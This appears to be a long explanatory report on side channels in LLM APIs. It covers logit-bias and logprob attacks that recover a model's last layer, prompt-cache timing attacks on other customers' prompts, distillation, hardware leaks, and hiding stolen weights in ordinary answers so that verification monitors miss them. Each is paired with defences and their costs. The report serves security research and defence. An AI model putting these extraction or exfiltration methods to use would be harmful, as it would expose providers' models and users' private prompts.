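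Rate limits for individual users can reveal information to the service itself instead of to other customers. To count a person's requests, the service normally has to know which requests came from the same person. *STAR* (2026), which proposes an anonymous way to enforce limits, gives AI services that handle health questions as an example of where this privacy risk matters.

### Usage fields and response headers

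Usage fields can state outright what response times only suggest, as the cached-token counts in Fahey's tests of OpenRouter did for shared caches.

Customers can also tell from the number of input tokens how finely the provider's tokenizer divides a text, even if the vocabulary is secret, as it was for Claude 3. If a provider charges for hidden reasoning and reports its length, customers learn how much the model wrote without seeing any of it.

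These figures go only to the customer who made the request, so they reveal little about other people unless customers share a cache or an account.

Response headers, the technical fields sent with an answer, could disclose similar facts. A header with the server's processing time would exclude the network delays that make timing unreliable. A header with a shared account's remaining allowance would show each team how much the others were using. But none of the studies that estimated the size or architecture of models relied on headers.

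## Which mitigations hold up, and what do they cost?

The mitigations that hold up best remove a signal completely, but customers lose a useful feature or some speed as a result. Most of the others only make the signal harder to collect. Few of these mitigations have been tested against an informed adversary, meaning an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it.

### Protecting the last layer

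Carlini and colleagues proposed eight defences against their own attack on the output projection. The simplest is to remove logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues agreed that this would work, because in 2024 they knew of no way to recover a model's complete token scores without it. Ellis and colleagues have since estimated the width of open models from logprobs alone, though only roughly and at many times the cost. To block that method, a provider must also remove logprobs.

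Either way, customers lose legitimate uses. Researchers have used logit bias to control a model's wording and to imitate fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) without changing any weights. Carlini and colleagues doubted that providers could hide this information completely in the long run, partly because customers want it and because other API settings might reveal it.

A block-list would preserve some of these uses. Customers could ban a token but not raise or lower its score by a chosen amount. A company could still keep a swear word out of its chatbot's answers, but a researcher could not make "yes" slightly less likely. Carlini and colleagues expected a block-list to stop their attack but reported no experiment.

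OpenAI chose the cheaper option of stopping customers from using logit bias and logprobs together. In 2023, it had similarly stopped them from combining logprobs with a setting that repeated the prompt in the answer. Carlini and colleagues tested the newer defence by designing new attacks to get around it, using no logprobs. The best one needed about 3.7 requests to recover each token's score, roughly 15 times the original method's 0.25. They didn't run it on OpenAI's models because of the extra cost.

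They also calculated that no other method could do much better. If the API returns only one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, each answer carries at most about 17 bits of information, which is enough to distinguish about 131,000 tokens. Their best attack needed less than twice the theoretical minimum number of requests, assuming that the scores are independent and evenly spread, which real scores aren't. The fix therefore raises the price of an attack by a fairly predictable amount, but a competitor could still afford it. An $800 measurement would cost about $12,000 if the cost rose in proportion to the number of requests.

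The high price of finding the subspace that contains a model's answers protects the model only until one person pays it and publishes the subspace. Finlayson and colleagues point out that others can then reconstruct all the token scores for a new prompt from a small fraction of them. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, this cuts the work by a factor of about 24.

### Noise, a new last layer and a false width

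Adding noise to the scores makes the pattern harder to detect but doesn't remove it. If the service added new random noise to every answer, a customer could reduce the noise to about a tenth by repeating the request 100 times and averaging the results. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested noise that stayed the same whenever a prompt was repeated. They added it to scores they had already recovered from ada, babbage and GPT-2, and found that more noise made the recovered matrix less accurate. They called these experiments preliminary and didn't measure how much the noise would harm the model's answers.

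Quantisation also introduces small errors, but these don't protect the model. When the researchers stored the weights of LLaMA 7B with 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, they recovered the same hidden dimension from the same number of answers.

To remove the pattern itself, Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing the output projection with two matrices and a nonlinear step between them, so that the scores no longer lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. This works only if the vector between the matrices is longer than the vocabulary. With LLaMA's 32,000 tokens, the second matrix would need more than a billion weights, about eight times as many as the output projection of the smallest LLaMA model. With 100,000 tokens, it would need more than 10 billion.

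Finlayson and colleagues also consider architectures without the bottleneck, such as models that process text as single bytes instead of tokens. These models have only a few hundred possible outputs at each step, fewer than the width of a typical model, so their scores can vary freely and reveal nothing about the width. Switching to such an architecture would stop the attack completely and fix some problems that large vocabularies cause, but the researchers call it the most expensive of the three defences they discuss, because the company would have to train a new model.

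The least demanding of the eight defences is to make the model look wider than it is. After training, the company adds extra columns to the output projection and feeds them random numbers. These columns affect the output enough to look real but leave the answers almost unchanged. Carlini and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. They tested it only against their original method, not against someone who suspected the trick. Even if the disguise works perfectly, an observer still learns that the real width is at most 1,024.

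### Why limits and detection struggle

Usage limits and abuse detection leave the signal in place but are meant to stop anyone from collecting enough of it. Both are weak against someone with many accounts. If each account can send 800 requests about a prompt, ten accounts can send 8,000. A detector that checks each account separately can miss this, because each of the ten may look like an ordinary customer. The company can count requests across all accounts, but a shared count can itself leak what other customers have been asking.

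Researchers had proposed several detectors for earlier attacks on machine-learning models, but later work showed that attackers could often evade them. Carlini and colleagues therefore thought a robust detector would have to improve on the best existing ones.

Attacks should be easier to detect when they require more requests. Measuring the width of ada in 2024 took fewer than 2 million requests, which a busy customer might send anyway. A typical run of Ellis and colleagues' method would need around 10 billion. Restrictions that increase the number of requests an attack needs can therefore help even if they don't prevent it. This is a reasonable expectation, but none of these studies tested a detector against such a large attack.

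### Separating customers' caches

Cache defences have had much more testing. The most direct defence is to give each customer a separate cache. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* recommends this as complete protection against leaks between users, and predicts that providers would keep much of the benefit of caching because different customers rarely send prompts with the same long opening.

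Whether that is true depends on the traffic. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured how much stored work a service could reuse on three public datasets:

| Dataset | Reuse within one user's prompts | Reuse between users |
|---|---|---|
| Multiturn Chat | 31% | 9% |
| ShareGPT V3 | 7% | 25% |
| Prompt Multitasks | 0% | 63% |

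Separate caches would keep most of the reuse in the first dataset and none in the third. The third dataset resembles a service where many people each send one request using the same template, such as "Summarise the following email".

Two groups, including Yan and Zhang (2026) in *Mirage*, measured how much longer customers waited for the first token when each customer had a separate cache.

| Work | Model | Increase in time to first token |
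|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 2.3% to 8.9% |
| Chu and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | 8.3% to 38.9% |
| Yan and Zhang | A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | 44% to 46% |

Both groups were promoting an alternative to separate caches and tested traffic in which users' prompts overlapped, so these figures may overstate the effect on other services. A busy service also loses capacity, because it has to process the same prompt opening again for every customer. In a test with Llama 3 8B, Yan and Zhang found that a server with separate caches could handle about 14 requests a second. When 24 requests arrived each second, a server with a shared cache completed about 1.6 times as many as one with separate caches.

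Separate caches give strong protection. Yan and Zhang tried three published attacks on three models. Without a defence, the attack by Song and colleagues identified a hidden word on the DeepSeek model 92% of the time. With separate caches, no attack on any model succeeded more than 1% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Knowing about this defence doesn't help an attacker, because another customer's prompt no longer affects the attacker's response times. But the provider has to separate the right people, and Fahey's tests of OpenRouter showed that this can fail when strangers share one set of credentials.

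Companies that run open models themselves can separate customers by keeping a different index of stored prompts for each one, or by using a cache salt, an extra value that the software combines with the prompt when it labels the stored results. Two customers with different salts get different labels for identical text, so their prompts never match. Colleagues who trust each other can use the same salt and still reuse each other's stored results. Yan and Zhang tested both approaches in versions of SGLang, and both reduced the attacks to about the level of guessing.

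### Sharing only what is safe to share

Chu and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost speed with SafeKV, a system that separates only sensitive text. It keeps each new piece of a prompt private until a background check clears it for sharing. Simple rules check for things like email addresses and phone numbers, a small language model checks for less obvious personal information, and a larger model reviews the uncertain cases. If a shared piece later attracts a suspicious burst of requests, the system makes it private again. In the best cases, SafeKV cut the extra delay from separate caches by about 41% and let the server handle 2.66 times as much work.

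The protection depends on how well the check identifies sensitive text. A phone number is easy to recognise, but a sentence about a planned merger may contain nothing that looks private. Yan and Zhang found that SafeKV reduced the success rate of the three attacks to at most 2%, slightly worse than complete separation. They suspect the remaining successes came from sensitive text that the system wrongly cleared for sharing.

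### Delaying the fast answers

A provider can also keep the shared cache but delay cached answers so that they take as long as uncached ones. The cache still saves computing power, but customers no longer get faster answers. Chu and colleagues cite earlier work in which caching cut the time to first token by up to 73%. At that rate, an answer that would start after 400 milliseconds without caching could start after 108, but the delay would push it back to 400.

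The delay also has to be longer than one might expect, because uncached answers don't all take the same time and someone who repeats a measurement can notice even a small difference between two sets of times. Yan and Zhang tested several kinds of delay against a classifier meant to separate cached answers from uncached ones, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When they copied the normal spread of uncached times, the classifier scored 0.67. The score stayed close to 0.5 in every run, averaging 0.53, only when they delayed every answer until it took about as long as the slowest 3% of uncached answers.

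Their system, Mirage, therefore uses this long delay only when someone seems to be guessing. To discover an unknown word, an attacker has to try many words after the same opening, whereas a genuine user normally continues it in only one way. Mirage counts the different continuations of each sensitive opening across all accounts, so creating more accounts doesn't help the attacker. When the count passes a threshold, Mirage delays all answers to prompts with that opening. The count falls over time, but after two quick guesses it takes more than two minutes to drop back below the threshold.

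In a test of one defence with Llama 3 8B, a genuine first request took 150 milliseconds, about the same as with no defence. Requests with the same opening took 418 milliseconds during an attack. A system that always delayed sensitive requests took about 417 milliseconds every time.

Mirage has also had the most thorough test against an informed attacker of any defence in this section, though its own designers ran it. They assumed the attacker knew every rule and setting but couldn't see the current count. The classifier scored 0.96 on an undefended server after 20 measurements of each prompt, and 0.53 with Mirage. When it could also use the gaps between later tokens, it scored between 0.56 and 0.63 on the DeepSeek model, so Mirage greatly reduced the leakage but didn't eliminate it.

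The defence is "provable", as the paper's title puts it, only under conditions that can fail, such as the system having recognised the opening as sensitive. Mirage relies more on behaviour than SafeKV does, but it still adds no delay for text it classifies as public. By default, it also allows one guess at normal speed. One guess is little help to an attacker trying to discover unknown words, but it is enough for someone who already has a complete contract to check whether somebody else has sent it. Genuine users also get slower answers whenever somebody else probes an opening they use.

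Delay doesn't hide a cache match if the API tells customers how many tokens it read from the cache or charges less for them, because an attacker can then detect the match without timing anything. A provider that relies on delay would also have to remove those details from responses and bills. Separate caches avoid this problem because one customer's request can't match another customer's cached text.

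Customers can use their own prompts to learn details about a model, such as the type of transformer behind OpenAI's embedding model. Providers can hide these details only by delaying every cached answer or by not caching at all. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* leaves providers to decide whether this is worth the lost speed. It also recommends that they publish how widely they share each cache, which costs almost nothing. A company that knows its employees share a cache can then set up a separate API organisation for its legal team.

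Padding encrypted traffic makes messages larger, and batching it makes the text appear in bursts. Neither defence eliminated the leak when *Whisper Leak* tested them on GPT-4o mini.

### What outside auditors lose

Removing logprobs also makes it harder for customers to check what they are buying. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the subspace containing a model's outputs can identify the model. They tested an output from a small Pythia model saved partway through training, and it fitted that version's subspace but not those of the earlier and later versions. A customer could use this to infer what kind of change a provider had made. If the logprobs changed but the subspace stayed the same, the provider might have edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changed too, the provider had probably retrained or replaced the whole model.

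Customers can detect a change with far less information than that. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a one-letter prompt repeatedly and recorded the logprobs of the likeliest first tokens. Even an unchanged model gives slightly different numbers each time, partly because the other requests that a server is processing affect its arithmetic. The researchers therefore compared averages from two periods:

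$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and each *ā* is one token's average logprob in the first or second period. If the average for "The" moves from −0.41 to −0.52 and the average for "A" moves from −1.90 to −1.84, then *S* is (0.11 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.085. To test whether chance could explain the size of *S*, the researchers shuffled the measurements between the two periods many times and recalculated *S* each time.

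They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models, and it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use only text. An earlier project that monitored five models with benchmark questions stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

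Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each a model as served by a particular provider) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. All but three affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. The researchers set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed smaller changes. They also couldn't tell a new model from new hardware or software. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

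Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter returned logprobs, and the strongest commercial models no longer do. The lack of logprobs has limited other audits too. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) needed a model's score for a particular action, which closed APIs don't provide, so it used a weaker yes-or-no test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The other closed models it tried either rejected requests for logprobs or returned no usable ones.

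Auditors can still learn a lot from text alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that looks for prompts where a small change to the model noticeably alters which token it chooses. The method performed about as well as those that use logprobs, and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method. However, it works best at a low temperature, and several of the newest commercial models don't let customers lower it.

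Output text can also reveal that a service is selling a different model altogether. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers that claim to offer access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service isn't available. They found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services. They tested eight models at each of three resellers, using a tool that identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (46%) didn't match the advertised model. For example, two services claimed to sell GPT-5, but their answers looked more like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

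Four of the 11 mismatches are weak evidence of fraud because the model detected was newer or larger than the one advertised, and a reseller would have little reason to supply such a model secretly. In a controlled test, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of genuine cases and missed 5% of substitutions, but that test covered only three advertised models. Passing the identity check doesn't guarantee good service. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed but answered only about 37% of questions correctly on a medical exam, compared with 84% for Google's own service.

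A dishonest reseller could also prepare for such a check. *KBF* (2026), which proposes another text-based audit, cites research in which fine-tuning made a cheaper model pass as a more expensive one. A provider could similarly evade logprob checks by recognising the auditor's prompt and sending it to the old model.

### Why a provider might still hide them

Providers have good reason to withhold these signals. A full set of token probabilities contains much more information than the generated text, and a competitor can use it to train a copy of the model. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge this, and their method makes such data cheaper to collect.

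Security is another reason to hide probabilities. Carlini and colleagues thought that knowing a model's last layer might make other attacks on it more effective and might reveal how a company's fine-tuning service works. Probabilities can also help outsiders recover hidden prompts, so hiding the probabilities protects the businesses that build on the model as well as the company that trained it. The provider doesn't know in advance which uses of the probabilities will become dangerous.

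Providers can have good reasons to keep updates secret, too. They change their software and hardware to run models more efficiently, and they change the models to block new ways around their safeguards. If outsiders can detect every change, they can tell when a safeguard has been updated and start testing the new one. Many changes an audit detects may not affect customers, yet the provider could explain them only by describing how it runs its service.

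Finlayson and colleagues still think the benefits of openness are greater. They argue that knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor build a better one, and that copying and prompt recovery were already possible without their method. The first argument is convincing, but only for width. The second is weaker, because making a known attack 24 times cheaper can make it worth running.

Customers who monitor a model may need far less access than attackers do. Chauvin and colleagues' hourly checks use 24 requests a day, each for a single token. A typical run of Ellis and colleagues' method uses 10 billion requests. At 24 requests a day, that would take one account more than a million years, or a million accounts more than a year. A provider could therefore offer a small daily allowance of logprobs that supports basic monitoring but reveals little about the model. The allowance would be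 too small for customers who use logprobs in every request, and nobody has tested one against a determined attacker.

Providers could also prove which model they are running without revealing any probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues mention a cryptographic method that does this, but each proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. A faster method works only if the provider cooperates. Providers could instead run the logprob checks themselves and publish the results, but customers would have to trust the providers' reports.

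### The mitigations compared

"Informed test" in this table means a test against an attacker who knew about the defence.

| Mitigation | Channel | Strength of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias and logprobs | Last layer and width | Strong: the known methods need at least one of them | Less control over wording, no confidence scores, harder auditing |
| Replace logit bias with a block-list | Last layer | Plausible but untested | Customers can ban tokens but not adjust their scores |
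| Forbid logit bias and logprobs together | Last layer | Informed test: about 15 times as many requests, but not blocked | Small, except for customers who used both |
| Add noise to the scores | Last layer | Preliminary | Less accurate probabilities; harm to answers not measured |
| Limit requests or detect abuse | Last layer | Weak against many accounts; attackers have beaten similar detectors | Privacy risk if the provider pools users' requests |
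| Change the last layer | Last layer | Strong in theory | A billion or more extra weights, or a new model |
| Disguise the width | Width | One demonstration on GPT-2 Small; no informed test | Very small |
| Separate caches | Other users' prompts | Strong: attacks succeeded 1% of the time at most | First token 2% to 46% later in tests; less capacity |
| Share only text judged safe | Other users' prompts | Good, but depends on recognising sensitive text | Some lost speed |
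| Delay every cached answer | Other users' prompts, model type | Good if the delay is long enough | Customers lose the speed of caching |
| Delay only during suspected probing | Other users' prompts | Informed test by its designers: a small leak remains | Slower answers for genuine users of a probed opening |
| Pad or batch traffic | Topic of a conversation | Reduces the leak but doesn't close it | More data, or text that arrives in bursts |

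## What does this mean for protecting frontier weights?

Side channels in a frontier model's API are a smaller threat to the company that owns it than theft of the stored weights or distillation. Stealing the weights gives an intruder the whole model, and distillation gives a competitor part of its behaviour. Researchers with only a customer's access have so far obtained a few architectural details and, for two small OpenAI models, the last layer.

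### Where RAND places these attacks

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal a model, from phishing to a military takeover. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It uses "side channel" for signals that hardware gives off or shares, such as electricity use, sound, radio emissions and cache activity. It lists attacks through an API separately, as "model extraction", and gives the recovery of OpenAI models' embedding matrices as an example.

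RAND's experts estimated how likely each attack was to succeed for five kinds of attacker, on a scale from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The attackers' budgets range from up to $1,000 for an amateur to up to $1 billion for a state's top-priority operation (definitions reproduced in RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*; Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

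| Attack | Amateur | Lone professional | Crime syndicate or insider | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Extending access already gained | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or recruiting insiders | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction through an API | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
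| Hardware side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These scores are rough averages of opinions that sometimes differed enormously. Some experts thought model extraction was very easy, and others thought it was obviously infeasible. The scores are also for attacks on a hypothetical ordinary technology company with only basic security, so a well-defended laboratory should resist many of them better.

An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if it didn't obtain them. The scores therefore don't show how much of the model an attacker would get. A bribe might get an attacker past one barrier or provide the entire model, but the 2024 extraction method can recover at most the last layer.

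RAND also describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the corresponding kind of attacker. The levels are cumulative, and most of their measures have nothing to do with the API. At SL2, a company keeps its weights only on servers, not on laptops. At SL3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, the company reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and requires them to use software that hinders copying. It also limits how many requests can come from the same credentials, though someone with many accounts can get around that. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the company stores the weights.

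### The whole model or some of its skills

According to RAND, someone who steals a model's weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to use it. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief can also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer can't take it back.

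This has happened at least once, and arguably twice, to a model that was among the most capable of its time. RAND cites 2023 press reports about a Meta model and 2024 reports about a model from the French company Mistral.

Distillation gives a competitor less, but it takes only an API account. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the advisory, the companies had collected billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

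If the advisory is right, ordinary companies have done what RAND's experts gave even a top-priority state operation only a 40% to 60% chance of doing. The two assessments may be compatible, because RAND was considering a student model that mimics the original's behaviour, whereas a company can benefit from copying just a few skills, such as programming. RAND also warned that the feasibility of distillation could change very quickly.

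*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a small-scale example of training one model on another's outputs. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and produced 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was that a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

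Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for powerful chips, according to Reuters. It also leaves a competitor dependent on someone else's progress, as the Shanghai researchers warned. A company that distils one model has to collect new data when a better one comes out, and by then the provider may have closed the company's accounts. A thief who has the weights can use the model without further access to the provider.

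Prices help explain why a competitor would choose distillation over a side channel. A typical run of Ellis and colleagues' method would cost $400,000. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, the same money could buy 8 billion tokens of the model's answers, not counting the cost of the questions. Those answers are far more useful for training a rival model than a rough estimate of Astra's width.

### How much does distillation explain?

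American and Chinese officials disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of the six companies' development strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns. These are good evidence that the companies valued the data, but not of how much of their models' ability came from it.

The advisory's account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. It says the company collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the advisory lists GPT-5 as a source model, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original R1, though it could have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

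A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

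To settle the question, someone would have to train the same large model with and without the American data and compare the results. Until then, it is safer to say that distillation helped than that it explains most of the progress. Distillation has given competitors material they use in their products, and there seems to be no public case of a competitor gaining anything comparable from an API side channel.

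Distillation is also harder to prevent by restricting the API. A provider can withhold token probabilities, but the Shanghai researchers needed only text, which is what the provider sells. Providers also hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, partly to protect it from competitors. However, *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) describes research from August 2026 that obtained this hidden text from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

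The three US agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers makes the collected data less valuable without alerting the collector. But if the company suspects the wrong customer, a legitimate product gets worse answers and its developer doesn't know why.

### Observers on or near the hardware

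A remote API customer sees only what the service returns and when. Someone whose program runs on the same machine can also observe how the hardware handles each step of the calculation, and someone nearby may pick up the hardware's physical emissions. RAND gives a Cold War example in which the CIA used microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to listen to a cipher machine.

According to RAND, many experts think hardware side channels carry too little data for anyone to steal something as large as a whole frontier model through one. At 1,000 bytes a second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take almost 32 years, but leaking a 32-byte encryption key would take about a thirtieth of a second. RAND still takes these channels seriously because a stolen key could let an intruder decrypt the weights or log in to the system that stores them.

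Some hardware studies have recovered details of a neural network's architecture, as in the two shared-server cases above. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *MoEcho* that earlier work of this kind mostly targeted a model's parameters or structure. Their study, like other recent ones on language models, targeted users' text.

Ding and colleagues exploited the routing in mixture-of-experts models. In DeepSeek-V2 Lite, an open model, each token passes through only 6 of the 64 main experts in a layer, and the choice depends on the text. Prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia produced clearly different workloads for 353 of the model's 1,664 experts. Prompts about liver cancer and colon cancer, which are more alike, did so for only 85.

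Researchers ran the model on a workstation with an AMD Threadripper Pro processor and an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card. From traces of its activity, they inferred private details in synthetic healthcare prompts 99.8% of the time and reconstructed 92.8% of the model's responses, but they did not recover any weights. The observer also needed unusual access, either to the same processor core as the victim's program or to the graphics card's performance counters.

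The results in *Detokenization Leaks*, from a laptop and a desktop, also concern only text. A model outputs a number for each token, and software converts it to text by looking it up in a table. Different tokens use different parts of the table, so the lookups leave different traces in the processor's cache. An unprivileged program could read those traces, but only if it ran on the same physical core.

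Data can leak more directly when hardware fails to separate programs. LeftoverLocals, a flaw researchers revealed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in a graphics processor's memory. RAND notes that this data might include weights as well as responses. The attacker's program had to run on the same machine, so an ordinary API customer couldn't exploit the flaw.

These results matter most for companies that share their hardware with strangers or let other organisations run their models. They are less informative about a frontier model spread across many processors in a guarded data centre. As a precaution, RAND's SL4 includes confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a program is using it.

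### Slowing the weights on their way out

A frontier model's size also protects it from ordinary theft. The weights take up terabytes, so if a company limits how much data can leave the servers that hold them, an intruder needs time to get the weights out, which gives the company time to notice the theft.

Weights are hard to protect because a model's servers have to send data out all day, often hundreds of gigabytes of it. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), one of whom worked at Anthropic, considered an intruder who controls a server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. A simple filter could catch long strings of numbers, but not information hidden in the choice of one plausible word over another.

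Their defence is to have a separate, isolated server check the answers. A model chooses its tokens using random numbers, which the software generates from a starting value called a seed. A second server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore choose nearly the same tokens, so an answer that differs too much is suspicious. Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the second server already has the complete text and can process its tokens in parallel, as in prefill.

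The match isn't perfect, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs, and an intruder could hide a little data in those differences. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, the researchers calculated that less than 0.5% of the outgoing data could carry stolen information without detection. If a company sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, an intruder could hide up to 5 gigabytes in it, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take at least 200 days instead of about one.

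The researchers calculated this figure rather than measuring it in an attempted theft from a frontier company, and they tested only models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. They also give two different false-alarm rates, 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of results. The difference would matter a great deal to a service that produces billions of tokens a day.

Rinberg and colleagues present the method as a step from SL3 to SL4. They suggest that a very slow theft may no longer be worthwhile, because the model could be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. That is reasonable if the thief is a commercial rival, but less reassuring if the concern is a dangerous ability, such as helping to build a weapon, because the stolen model would keep that ability even after better models came out.

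Thieves can also compress the weights, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how this makes theft easier. If an intruder stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, the 200 days would become 50. The paper also discusses limiting the data that moves between a company's own machines, as well as the data that leaves the building. For example, images need much more outgoing capacity than text, so a company could separate the servers that hold the language model from those that send images to users. The connection between them would then only have to carry the language model's output.

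Even attempts to isolate a network completely can fail. One expert told RAND that highly classified networks, which are supposed to be cut off from the internet, had unintended contact with it about 300 times a year.

Limits on outgoing data don't stop the 2024 API attack, because the matrices it recovered were tiny compared with the full set of weights. A check for tampered answers would also have missed it, since the attack used unaltered answers from a server that was working properly. To prevent that kind of leak, a provider has to restrict what its API returns.

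### Does it matter if the architecture leaks?

Researchers disagree about the value of the architectural details that API side channels reveal. Such details could help a competitor judge a model's cost and ability, and could make later attacks easier. Zheng and colleagues, for example, needed to know the architecture to recover a transformer block.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a broader reason for secrecy, which is to protect what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Unlike a stolen model, which is useful immediately, a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. According to the report, outsiders may be able to infer parts of an architecture from a model's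 outputs and response times. It recommends restricting what APIs disclose at the second of its five security levels and above.

Finlayson and colleagues take the opposite view, at least about width, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. An architectural leak may not help someone who steals the weights, because RAND points out that the thief might be able to infer the architecture from them. For example, if a stolen file contains an output projection with 100,000 rows and 8,192 columns, the model's width is 8,192.

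The sceptics have the better case when the leak is only a number. A competitor who knows that a model has about 500 billion parameters still has to work out how to choose the data, keep the training stable and pay for the computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that even a training recipe, a much richer secret, is worth little to someone without the chips, data and engineers to use it. The available estimates of model size are also rough.

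The case for secrecy is stronger when a leak would reveal a method competitors haven't thought of. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who learned of it before publication could have made all their later language models more useful. No API side channel has exposed anything comparable. The closest case is the finding that OpenAI's embedding model was decoder-only, a design that was already common.

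Details of a model's architecture are more likely to leak through people than through an API. RAND explains that many researchers and engineers need to know the architecture to do their jobs, and any of them could disclose it from memory. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted put leaks through people at the top of their list of threats, including careless remarks at conferences and social events. An employee could reveal a model's exact width in one sentence, whereas measuring it through a restricted API could take billions of requests and still produce the wrong answer.
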